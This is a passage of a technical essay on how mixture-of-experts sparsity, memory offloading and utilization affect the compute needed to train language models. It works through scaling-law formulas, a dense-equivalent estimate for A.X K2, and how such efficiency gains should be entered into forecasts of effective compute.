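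Offloading can provide the missing room. If the software divides the work as ZeRO-Offload does, the GPUs keep 2 bytes per parameter, or 2.6 TB in total. The other 18 TB fit easily into the servers' 48 TB of CPU memory. But the gradients and updated values of all 1.3 trillion parameters then have to cross the links in every step, while each token needs arithmetic for only 40 billion. With s as the GPU's speed, b as the link's speed and T as the number of tokens per step, the earlier formula becomes

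**transfer time ÷ computation time = (total ÷ active) × s / (2bT)**

On a single V100, the two times are now equal at about 93,000 tokens per step instead of 2,900.

Large runs process far more tokens than that in each step. *Multi-View Latent MoE* used 7.9 million tokens per step, which would keep the 512 GPUs busy for about 75 seconds. Moving the gradients and parameters between GPU and CPU memory would take about 3.5 seconds at 48 GB per second per server. The CPUs would need about another 10 seconds for the update, at the speed Ren and colleagues measured. Even if none of this overlapped with the GPUs' work, offloading would make each step only about 18% longer.

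Memory stops being the limit if the model trains on more text per active parameter. The model that the cluster can train in 90 days is then smaller:

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters at 32 to 1 | Model state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 billion | 1.3 trillion | 21 TB |
| 100 | 18 billion | 580 billion | 9 TB |
| 400 (as for DeepSeek-V3) | 9 billion | 290 billion | 4.6 TB |

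Every developer in the earlier table that reports a token count used at least about 250 tokens per active parameter. At such ratios the model fits in the GPUs' own memory, but only if the software divides it among them. At 400 tokens per active parameter, the model state would fill 144 V100s, while a dense model with 9 billion parameters would need five.

Sparsity also makes offloading more useful for pretraining on one GPU. In 90 days, a single V100 could train a model with 0.4 billion active parameters on 400 tokens per active parameter. With 32 total parameters for each active one, the model would have about 13 billion parameters, the largest size that ZeRO-Offload could fit on that GPU. Training a dense model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter would take the same GPU 13 years. The 90-day estimate optimistically assumes that the V100 runs as fast with many small experts as with a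 dense model.

Newer GPUs have more memory, and large clusters have more than they need to hold the models they have time to train. The 512 B200s that SK Telecom planned to use for A.X K2 have about 180 GB each, or 92 TB in total, while the model state would take 11 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. SK Telecom derived the model's total size from its compute budget, then chose the number of experts to reach that size. With 70 days of training, 20 tokens per active parameter and a 32-to-1 ratio of total to active parameters, memory would be a tighter limit than compute only on clusters of fewer than about 200 B200s.

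A sparse model can fit in memory and still be too slow to train, because utilization depends on the model's design. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, combined predictions of loss and speed for a cluster of 32 B200s running for five days. For a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, the lowest predicted loss came from the sparsest model they considered, which leaves 98.5% of its parameters unused for each token. But the cluster could not perform that much useful computation in five days for any model with a sparsity above 96%, or a ratio of total to active parameters of about 25 to 1. When they fixed GPU time instead of FLOP, the sparsest model was no longer the best.

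## Estimating the compute a sparse model saves

A sparse model usually reaches a lower loss than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic. The efficiency gain expresses this advantage in compute:

**efficiency gain = compute a dense model needs for a given loss ÷ compute the sparse model used to reach it**

For a fair comparison, both models have to suit their compute budgets. A dense model that is far too small for its training data wastes compute, so comparing a sparse model with it would exaggerate the gain.

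The ratio of total to active parameters is easier to calculate than the gain, but it is much larger. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeekMoE as an example. That model has 16 billion total parameters and 2.8 billion active ones, and it performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. The ratio is 5.7 (16 divided by 2.8), while the gain is about 2.5 (7 divided by 2.8).

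The difference arises because a sparse model uses and trains each expert on only some of the text. In SK Telecom's A.X K2, each token goes to 8 of 256 routed experts, so the average expert learns from a 32nd of the 8.2 trillion training tokens, or about 256 billion. A dense model would use every parameter for every token. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, 21 times as many as it uses for each token, but its gain would be 21 only if it predicted text as well as a dense model of the same size trained on the same data.

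### Early estimates

*Switch Transformers* (2021) reported that Google's sparse models trained substantially faster than dense T5 models and learned far more from each training example than dense models of equivalent size. If two models do the same arithmetic per token, the one that needs fewer tokens also needs less compute, so such a speed-up is an efficiency gain. But a comparison with particular dense models cannot show whether the gain will last as models grow.

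Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, tested this with 168 models at DeepMind. They used six model sizes, three routing methods and up to 512 experts per layer, and trained every model on 130 billion tokens. Apart from an adjustment for very small and very large numbers of experts, their formula is

**log(loss) = a log N + b log E + c log N × log E + d**

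Here N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts. The effect of adding experts depends on b + c log N, which is negative for small models, so more experts lower the loss. This value moves towards zero as N grows, and at a large enough N, extra experts would stop helping. A formula without the term combining N and E mispredicted some losses by more than 0.2, mostly by predicting that large models with many experts would do better than they did.

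Clark and colleagues also defined an effective parameter count, the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss as a given sparse model. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so dividing the effective count by the number of active parameters gives the efficiency gain for that amount. Their results implied that the gain would shrink as models grew.

### More data and finer experts

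Fixing the number of tokens at 130 billion mattered a great deal. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) brings together two earlier findings, that the benefit of experts shrinks as the model grows if the number of tokens is fixed, and that it increases with the number of tokens if model size is fixed. Developers normally increase both, so an experiment that increases only model size makes sparse models look worse than they would in practice.

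Ludziejewski and colleagues trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and fitted a formula that covers both dense and sparse models:

**loss = a E^δ N^(α + γ ln E) + b E^ω D^(β + ζ ln E) + c**

For any fixed number of experts (E), this formula has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula, with one term for active parameters (N), one for training tokens (D) and a constant. Changing E changes the size of the N and D terms and how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

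For 10^22 FLOP of training compute, the formula gives an optimal dense model with 18.8 billion parameters, trained on 89 billion tokens. With 32 experts per layer, the optimal model has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens, about 1.5 times as many. Tian and colleagues' separate fits give a factor of 1.8 at the same compute. In both cases the sparse model should train on more text, although the formula gives the dense model only 4.7 tokens per parameter, far below the usual 20.

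Finer experts also helped. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study of fine-grained experts that attributed the fading benefit of sparsity partly to fixing the amount of training data and partly to fixing the size of the experts. When the researchers varied both, sparse models beat dense ones at every compute budget. Tian and colleagues also found that the gain grows with compute when each model trains on a suitable amount of text.

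### How the gain grows with sparsity

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, trained models in which each token left between 0% and 98% of the experts unused, on budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. At every budget, the lowest loss came from the sparsest models, provided that total size could grow freely. Their formula is

**loss = a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + d / ((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e**

Here N is the total parameter count, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of experts left unused. The fitted values of δ and γ are both about 0.16, so the fourth term depends almost entirely on N × (1 − S), which is roughly the number of active parameters. Adding unused experts therefore does little to reduce that part of the loss.

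The published coefficients also allow a direct estimate of the gain. At 10^20 FLOP, the best dense model has a predicted loss of about 2.59, and the best model that leaves 95% of its experts unused has about 2.32. A dense model needs about 6.8 × 10^20 FLOP to reach 2.32, so the gain is 6.8. The same calculation at other levels of sparsity gives:

| Experts unused per token | Total ÷ active experts | Efficiency gain at 10^20 FLOP |
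|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.8 |
| 98% | 50 | 10 |

Increasing the ratio from 4 to 50 raises the gain less than fourfold. The calculated gains are somewhat too high because the calculation treats the share of experts used as the share of parameters used. Every token also uses the attention parameters, and counting them lowers the gains by about a quarter if each token goes to one expert. The last row is the least certain. Abnar and colleagues left the 98% models out of the fit to test the formula, which explained 68% of the variation in those models' losses, compared with 99% for the models used in the fit.

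### The "Greater Leverage" formula

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group estimated the compute savings directly rather than the loss. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, on compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They first found suitable learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of data, then changed one part of the design at a time.

The share of experts used per token had the largest effect. In tests that varied it from 100% down to 0.8% without changing the arithmetic per token, the lowest share always gave the lowest loss. Using more, smaller experts lowered the loss up to a point, then raised it. Uneven routing moved that point towards larger experts. A single shared expert worked best at larger compute budgets.

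With logarithm bases that reproduce the published prediction, their formula is

**gain = (A + 0.0163)^(−k)**

**k = 0.0761 log10 C − 1.23 + 0.117 log2 G − 0.0167 (log2 G)²**

A is the share of experts that each token uses, including any shared expert, and C is training compute. G measures how fine the experts are, and equals twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert. At 10^22 FLOP with A = 3.1% and G = 12, k is 0.649 and the gain is

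(0.031 + 0.0163)^(−0.649) = 7.2.

The constant 0.0163 limits the gain from adding experts. Even if A fell almost to zero, the gain at this budget would be at most about 14.

A test of the prediction compared Ling-mini-beta, a sparse model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens and their final losses differed by about 0.01, but the dense model used 7.2 times as much compute. The formula predicts a gain of 6.5 at Ling-mini-beta's budget of about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it held up well at 17 times the largest budget in the main experiments. However, the test covers only one pair of models, and the 7.2 applies to training on equal amounts of text. A dense model with more parameters and less text might have reached the same loss with less compute.

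Other design choices can raise or lower the gain. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, find that the experts' share of the arithmetic should grow relative to attention's as compute increases. A layout tuned on small models may therefore lose some of its advantage in larger ones.

### When memory limits total size

These gains depend on developers being able to add as many experts as they like. When total size is fixed, more sparsity means fewer active parameters, which eventually raises the loss. Abnar and colleagues found that the best sparsity rises with total model size, but their detailed results show that it falls as compute grows if model size is fixed. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at Tencent, also found that larger models should use a smaller share of their parameters.

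Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for models that must run on particular hardware. Its memory must hold the parameters, at 2 bytes each, and a cache of intermediate results for 16,000 tokens, so the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. Each token uses one expert, so a model with one expert is dense.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB (RTX 4090) | 80 GB (H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
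|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 experts | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

A dense model performs better than a sparse one when compute is plentiful and memory is scarce. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 24 GB GPU holds at most 12 billion parameters, and 10^24 FLOP would train a dense model of that size on about 14 trillion tokens. A sparse model of the same total size would use fewer parameters for each token, so the same compute would train it on more text, but the extra text would help less than using all the parameters for each token.

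Sparse models can outperform dense models of the same total size when trained with the same compute. Ludziejewski and colleagues used equal compute to train a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and sparse models of the same total size with two and four experts. The sparse models reached a lower loss because they used fewer operations per token and could therefore train on more text.

### Counting GPU time instead of FLOP

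The laws above count only arithmetic, so they leave out the time GPUs spend waiting. Sarkar and colleagues measured how much this waiting time changes the best design. They fitted a formula for loss to about 150 sparse models with up to 79 billion total parameters, trained on budgets of up to 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP. Their formula resembles Abnar and colleagues' but also accounts for how fine-grained the experts are, and it defines sparsity as the share of parameters, rather than experts, that a token does not use.

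When only FLOP were counted, loss kept falling as sparsity rose to about 98%, the highest level the researchers tested. They do not expect this to continue to 100%. In their formula, loss rises steeply near that point, but they had no runs there to check it.

They then built software that models the cluster using measured speeds for matrix multiplication and communication. For each design, the software tries different ways of dividing the work among GPUs, rejects those that need more than 179 GB on any GPU, and picks the fastest. In tests on models with up to 18 billion active parameters, its utilization predictions were off by 9% to 13% on average.

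Sparser models run more slowly partly because each expert gets less work at a time. If a GPU processes 8,192 tokens and sends each one to 2 of 32 experts, each expert gets 512 tokens on average. With 96 experts, each gets about 171. GPUs are inefficient at small multiplications, and sending tokens between GPUs takes additional time. On 512 GPUs, the sparsest design needed 1.7 times as much time per useful operation as the least sparse one. Splitting experts more finely had a larger effect, a factor of 2.7.

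For the five-day run on 32 B200s described earlier, Sarkar and colleagues' best design had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest design. Under their formula, getting the same improvement from data alone would take roughly 40% more training tokens.

On a larger simulated cluster, with 256 B200s running for 20 days, the designs compared as follows:

| | Design with the lowest predicted loss | Design with the most useful computation |
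|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 96 | 32 |
| Useful computation (FLOP) | 1.23 × 10^23 | 1.94 × 10^23 |

The design with the lowest loss had 14.5 billion active parameters and left 95.6% of its parameters unused for each token. It did 37% less useful computation than the other design, so maximizing utilization did not give the lowest loss. Across training times of 10 to 40 days and clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs, the best sparsity stayed between 91.5% and 96.3%, or 12 to 27 total parameters for each active one, and did not rise steadily with the budget.

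The training runs test only part of this result. Sarkar and colleagues trained four models with up to 250 billion total parameters and correctly predicted how the models would rank by utilization. A model with 126 billion total parameters and very fine experts learned more per FLOP for much of training, but the 250-billion-parameter model overtook it earlier when progress was measured against hardware time instead. Those two models leave 95.6% and 96.6% of their parameters unused, so the comparison is better evidence about the fineness of experts than about the best level of sparsity. The gap between the two models at the end of the runs was also too small to separate them clearly.

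The exact optimum also depends on the software. The best design on the larger cluster was predicted to reach only 12% utilization, while DeepSeek-V3 ran at about a third of its GPUs' 16-bit peak with 94.5% of its parameters unused for each token. Sarkar and colleagues describe the training software they modelled as fairly basic, and better communication software could make sparser designs worthwhile. Their predictions for the 256-GPU cluster also extend to about 150 times the largest budget used to fit the formula.

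### Converting A.X K2 to its dense equivalent

A forecaster can use Tian and colleagues' formula to convert a sparse model's training compute into the compute a dense model would have needed. A.X K2 is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. Each token uses 9 of its 257 experts, including the shared one, so A is 3.5%. The model is 7,168 numbers wide and each expert is 2,048 wide, so G = 2 × 7,168 / 2,048 = 7. Its planned training compute is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

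The main uncertainty is how far the gain keeps growing with compute. The main experiments stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/5,000 of A.X K2's budget. The table shows the estimates if the gain stops growing there, stops at 10^22 FLOP, or keeps growing as the formula predicts. The last column gives the size of a dense model that would use the equivalent compute on the same 8.2 trillion tokens.

| Gain grows until | Efficiency gain | Dense-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Dense-equivalent size |
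|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 4.8 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 160 billion |
| 10^22 FLOP | 6.7 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 220 billion |
| 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 365 billion |

A reasonable estimate is therefore a gain of about 7, with a range of 5 to 11. The middle value requires the least extrapolation because Ling-mini-beta showed a similar gain in a direct comparison at about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Using A.X K2's total parameter count would give 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the central compute estimate.

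Whether this gain should raise a forecast depends on whether the historical trend already includes it.

### What could change the estimate

Formulas that agree at small scale can diverge at larger budgets. In Abnar and colleagues' formula, a dense model's loss cannot fall below about 1.40, however much compute it gets, while a model that leaves 95% of its experts unused for each token can reach about 1.22. At 10^24 FLOP, the formula therefore implies that a dense model would need hundreds of times as much compute to match the sparse one. This is implausible because a dense model that used all the sparse model's parameters for every token would need only about 20 times as much. The formula is useful within the range of its experiments but not for estimating how much compute a current sparse model saves.

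Models with the same loss do not always have the same abilities. Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted scores on language understanding and world knowledge equally well at all levels of sparsity, but on reading comprehension, denser models did better than sparse ones with the same loss. They suggest that such tasks depend more on computation per token.

Ling-mini-beta and the dense model it matched show a less consistent pattern:

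| Test | Dense, 6.1 billion | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| Average of all tests | 44.0 | 45.5 |

The sparse model scored much lower on BBH but higher on harder mathematics and programming, so the results do not show a general weakness in reasoning. A single estimate of compute savings based on loss can therefore be too high for some abilities and too low for others.

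Letting models write out their reasoning may narrow the gap between sparse and dense models on tasks where sparse models do worse. On school arithmetic problems, Abnar and colleagues found that longer written answers helped a sparse Qwen1.5 model more than they would be expected to help a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but they tested only one sparse model.

**Utilization.** A saving in FLOP becomes a smaller saving in GPU time if the sparse model runs less efficiently:

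**gain in GPU time = efficiency gain × sparse utilization ÷ dense utilization**

SK Telecom's training plan for A.X K2 implies a utilization of about 23% on its B200s. Assuming a dense model would reach 40% on the same GPUs, the sparse model's 5- to 11-fold gain would shrink to about 3- to 6-fold in GPU time. A forecast that already uses the sparse model's lower utilization should keep the original gain, because using the smaller one would count the loss twice.

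A server normally keeps every expert in memory, because users' requests may need any of them. At 2 bytes per parameter, A.X K2 takes up about 1.4 TB, enough to fill eight B200s with 180 GB each. The dense equivalents in the table would need only two to five B200s, but they would perform 320 to 730 billion operations per token, compared with about 66 billion for A.X K2. A company with enough requests to keep its GPUs busy can benefit from doing less arithmetic. Someone running the model for a few users still has to pay for all the memory, and might do better with a dense model.

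## Deciding where a gain belongs in a forecast

Forecasts of effective compute usually multiply spending, FLOP per dollar, utilization and efficiency gains. News that the same GPUs can train a larger model may change one of these factors, or it may mean only that an expected trend can continue, but often it doesn't change the forecast at all. Even a real saving, such as the roughly 7-fold gain for A.X K2, adds nothing to a forecast based on a trend that already includes savings of that kind.

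### Five questions

A forecaster can place a reported advance by asking these questions in order:

1. **Was the limit that moved holding training back?** Extra memory does not help a developer who is short of compute. In that case the advance means only a larger parameter count, unless the method also makes training faster or cheaper.
2. **Does the same cluster now do more useful arithmetic in the same time?** If so, utilization rises by that ratio.
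3. **Does the same result now take fewer FLOP?** If so, the ratio is an efficiency gain. If the limit was real but neither speed nor efficiency improved, the method removed an obstacle, and growth that would have stopped can continue.
4. **Does the trend in the forecast already contain gains of this kind?** If so, the forecaster should add nothing.
5. **Can developers repeat the gain?** A gain that can happen only once raises effective compute once and leaves its growth rate alone.

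The first three questions sort the methods from earlier sections as follows:

| Advance | What changed | Entry in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Disk offloading for dense pretraining on 512 V100s | Memory limit rose from 1 trillion to over 30 trillion parameters, while the compute limit stayed at 40 billion | Only a larger parameter count |
| Dividing the model among those GPUs | Memory limit rose from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, past the compute limit | Removed obstacle |
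| SuperOffload on one GH200 | Small models trained up to 67% faster | Utilization |
| Muon instead of AdamW | Same result with about half the training compute | Efficiency gain of about 2 |
| Sparse layers in A.X K2 | Same loss with about a seventh of the training compute | Efficiency gain of about 7 |

A method can have more than one entry in a forecast. ZeRO, for example, removed a memory obstacle and also raised utilization, because it left room for larger batches. If offloading provides the memory for a sparse model, the two methods share an entry, because the benefit already appears in the sparse model's efficiency gain and the forecast needs no extra factor for the memory.

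### Removing obstacles to scaling

In 2021, people interested in AI forecasting disagreed in online discussions about what ZeRO meant for their forecasts. Some noted that models had been growing tenfold or more a year, partly because engineers kept finding cheaper ways to run them. They saw ZeRO as a reason to expect models with 100 trillion parameters fairly soon. Others replied that forecasts should be based only on compute, since a model that fits on a cluster can still take decades to train.

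The calculation for 512 V100s partly supports the first group. When every GPU had to hold a full copy of the model, a developer could use the spare compute only to train a 2-billion-parameter model on more text, about 16 trillion tokens in 90 days. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with their published coefficients, predicts that a well-balanced run would reach the same loss with about a fifth of the compute. Dividing the model among GPUs therefore made much better use of the cluster.

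Training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters is still unrealistic, because the same cluster would need about 230 years to do it on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

The effect of removing an obstacle on a forecast depends on what the forecaster had assumed. Someone who extrapolated past growth in training compute had already assumed that engineers would keep solving such problems, so ZeRO was no reason to raise the forecast. Someone who expected growth to stop when models outgrew a single GPU should have gone back to extrapolating the trend.

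Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that work on model design has mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory and bandwidth run out, and training becomes too slow. Their examples of methods that ease these limits include MoE layers and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. Such methods may do little for a small model. For instance, keeping attention scores from growing too large barely changes a small model's loss but can prevent a large run from failing.

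This view fits ZeRO well, but it is incomplete for MoE layers. Ling-mini-beta matched a dense model that trained without trouble but used 7.2 times as much compute. Sparse layers thus save compute even when a dense model can be trained.

### Why small training runs miss some gains

Patel and Han also measured how much of the progress in pretraining came from models and how much from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public text dataset. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10^19 FLOP.

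The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open dense model. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest datasets, such as UltraFineWeb, are far larger and more carefully filtered. Since losses on different datasets are hard to compare, Patel and Han scored the models with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

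At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since a simple sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the gains gives a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. The recipes alone improved by about 24% per year.

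These runs were too small to show the benefit of memory methods. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters, whose model state takes less than 5 GB. A single V100 could hold the model and finish the run in about two and a half days, so dividing or offloading the model state would not improve the result.

Small dense runs also can't measure the gain from MoE layers, and small sparse runs would probably understate it. Tian and colleagues' formula gives A.X K2's design a gain of 3.4 at 10^19 FLOP, about half the central estimate for the full model.

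The data gain could be smaller in large runs. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the same material many times, which can do more harm than including some poor text.

### Gains in utilization

Forecasters can easily count a gain in utilization twice. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of a company that trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. Communication problems in the larger cluster reduce utilization to 40%, until engineers fix them and bring it back to 60%.

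If the company doubled its chips, its useful compute has also doubled. The engineers' repair was essential to that doubling because it let the new chips run as efficiently as the old ones. But a forecaster who counts the repair as a separate 1.5-fold gain gets a factor of 3 instead of 2.

Published figures suggest that much of the work on parallel training has had this effect. A comment on Byrnes's essay lists the following:

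| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 | 39% |

The number of chips rose more than 30,000-fold while utilization stayed within a factor of two. Without better software, utilization would probably have fallen sharply. A forecast that assumes constant utilization and growing clusters already depends on software continuing to improve.

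The same problem arises with new number formats. Suppose a new chip can work with shorter numbers, and engineers adapt the training software to use them, which cuts the cost of training by a factor of 1.3. If the forecast uses the new chip's higher peak speed, FLOP per dollar already includes this saving. Counting the software work as an efficiency gain would count the saving twice.

Byrnes also shows how a single headline can combine several entries. Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes's rough breakdown of this 600-fold drop is:

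- a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, which belongs to FLOP per dollar
- a factor of 2.5 from better use of the hardware, which belongs to utilization
- a factor of 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data, which together make an efficiency gain of 40

The breakdown is largely guesswork, but a forecaster who entered the whole factor of 600 as an efficiency gain and also used a trend in hardware prices would clearly count some of it twice. A 40-fold efficiency gain over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.9-fold a year implied by Patel and Han's small runs.

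### How fast efficiency has improved

Estimates based on larger collections of models are higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 measurements of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval of 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a 3-fold gain a year.

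Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress on tests instead, combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same. They attributed any further improvement among the leading models to better methods or data. Their central estimate was a 6-fold efficiency gain a year, but the three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range was 1 to 50.

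Whitfill and colleagues found a gain of about 3.5-fold a year from their time-horizon data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

Some of the disagreement comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The new model can reach the same capability with far less compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps developers catch up more than it helps them improve the most capable models. A trend based on how quickly others match old results may therefore be too fast for forecasting the frontier. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 6-fold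 estimate because a distilled model's compute total would omit the compute used to train the stronger model.

### What a 7-fold gain is worth

The annual rate determines how many years of efficiency progress a gain represents:

**years of progress = log(gain) ÷ log(annual efficiency gain)**

At 3-fold growth a year, a 7-fold gain equals log 7 ÷ log 3, or 1.8 years of growth. At 6-fold, it equals 1.1 years. These figures apply only if the gain comes on top of the trend, because a gain the trend already includes adds nothing to the forecast.

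A new gain moves a forecast date by less than this if training compute is also growing, because effective compute then rises faster and would reach the same level sooner even without the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models. If efficiency also improves 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, and a new 7-fold gain brings the date forward by about nine months.

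| Source of the efficiency trend | Gain per year | Efficiency progress in a 7-fold gain | Change in forecast date if compute grows 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.8 years | 9 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.6 years | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1.1 years | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 0.8 years | 6 months |

If training compute stopped growing, the date would move by the full amount in the third column. Each trend is also uncertain. Compute needs could halve every 5 to 14 months, so a 7-fold gain could represent 14 to 39 months of efficiency progress.

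### When the trend already includes the gain

The case against adding a new gain to a trend is that this would count the gain twice. The 3-fold annual figure is the combined effect of everything that made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Extending it assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements with a similar total effect, and a successful sparse design is one of those improvements.

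A trend of 3-fold a year implies a 9-fold efficiency gain over two years. A forecaster who multiplies this by 7 for sparse layers gets 63-fold, which is almost four years of progress at that rate. The same double counting occurs if the forecast starts from a model that is already sparse and applies the gain again, because that model's measured performance already reflects its sparse layers.

The argument does not prove that every gain belongs to the trend. Progress can speed up, and then the usual rate is too low. A useful check is to compare the complete training recipe at the start and end of a period:

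**extra gain = measured total gain ÷ gain predicted by the trend**

Suppose a forecast assumes that efficiency triples each year, or grows 9-fold over two years. A developer finds that its recipe has become 12 times as efficient in that time, and that sparse layers account for a factor of 7. The gain beyond the trend is 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.3, which equals about three months of progress at the trend rate. If the total were 9, the forecast would need no adjustment, even though most of the improvement came from sparse layers. The full factor of 7 would be on top of the trend only if the total reached 63.

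This check requires measuring the whole recipe, because separate gains often overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested several changes to small language models one at a time, and the individual gains multiplied to 21.7x. When they made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9x.

A gain can also fall outside what a trend measures. Ho and colleagues' 3-fold estimate covers pretraining up to 2023, so it excludes the reinforcement learning that later taught models to reason at length. Epoch AI puts the early gain from that training at roughly a factor of 10 on some science and mathematics tests. Adding this gain to a pretraining trend would not count it twice, but adding it to a trend based on recent test scores might. Sparse pretraining improves the same kind of text prediction that Ho and colleagues measured, so adding its gain to their trend could count it twice.

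### Gains that grow with scale

An efficiency trend can rise even if researchers invent nothing new. Epoch AI points out that a 10-fold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two models do not look that different. It finds two explanations plausible. One is better data, for which it says the researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case. The other is that some improvements save more compute as models grow.

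Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation by comparing LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time, with Transformers, the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models. They trained both at sizes from 1.6 million to about 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one. Most other changes they tested, including newer forms of normalization and position encoding, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

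They then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of typical compute for notable models in 2023. The total gain since 2012 came to 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers trained under the 2020 scaling law | 352 |
| From the 2020 scaling law to the 2022 one | 3.7 |
| Changes with about the same benefit at every scale, including MoE layers | 2.6 |

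Much of the measured progress could therefore come from using more compute with a few important ideas. The numbers are uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. In the conference abstract of the same paper, Gundlach and colleagues give a total of 6,930, about twice as high. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000 for the same period.

If gains grow with scale, the rate of progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of sparse Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against dense Transformers. The first rate is high because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute.

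The constant gain of 2 comes from earlier literature, since Gundlach and colleagues did not train sparse models themselves. Tian and colleagues' experiments suggest that the advantage of sparse models grows. If training compute rises 4.1-fold a year, their formula implies that the gain of A.X K2's design over a dense model would increase by about 15% a year, which is still far less than 63%.

A forecaster should therefore use the same baseline for the trend and for any new gain. For example, a forecaster cannot simply multiply a rate measured against LSTMs by a sevenfold compute saving measured against a dense Transformer. Davidson adds that the interval between measurements matters. In his hypothetical example, MoE layers reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A comparison across that range would include a large scale effect. A company that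 compares its methods every few months would see much less of this effect, because its compute grows only a little between measurements. Davidson thinks companies probably measure progress this way, but he has no data from them to confirm it.

### Efficiency progress also needs compute

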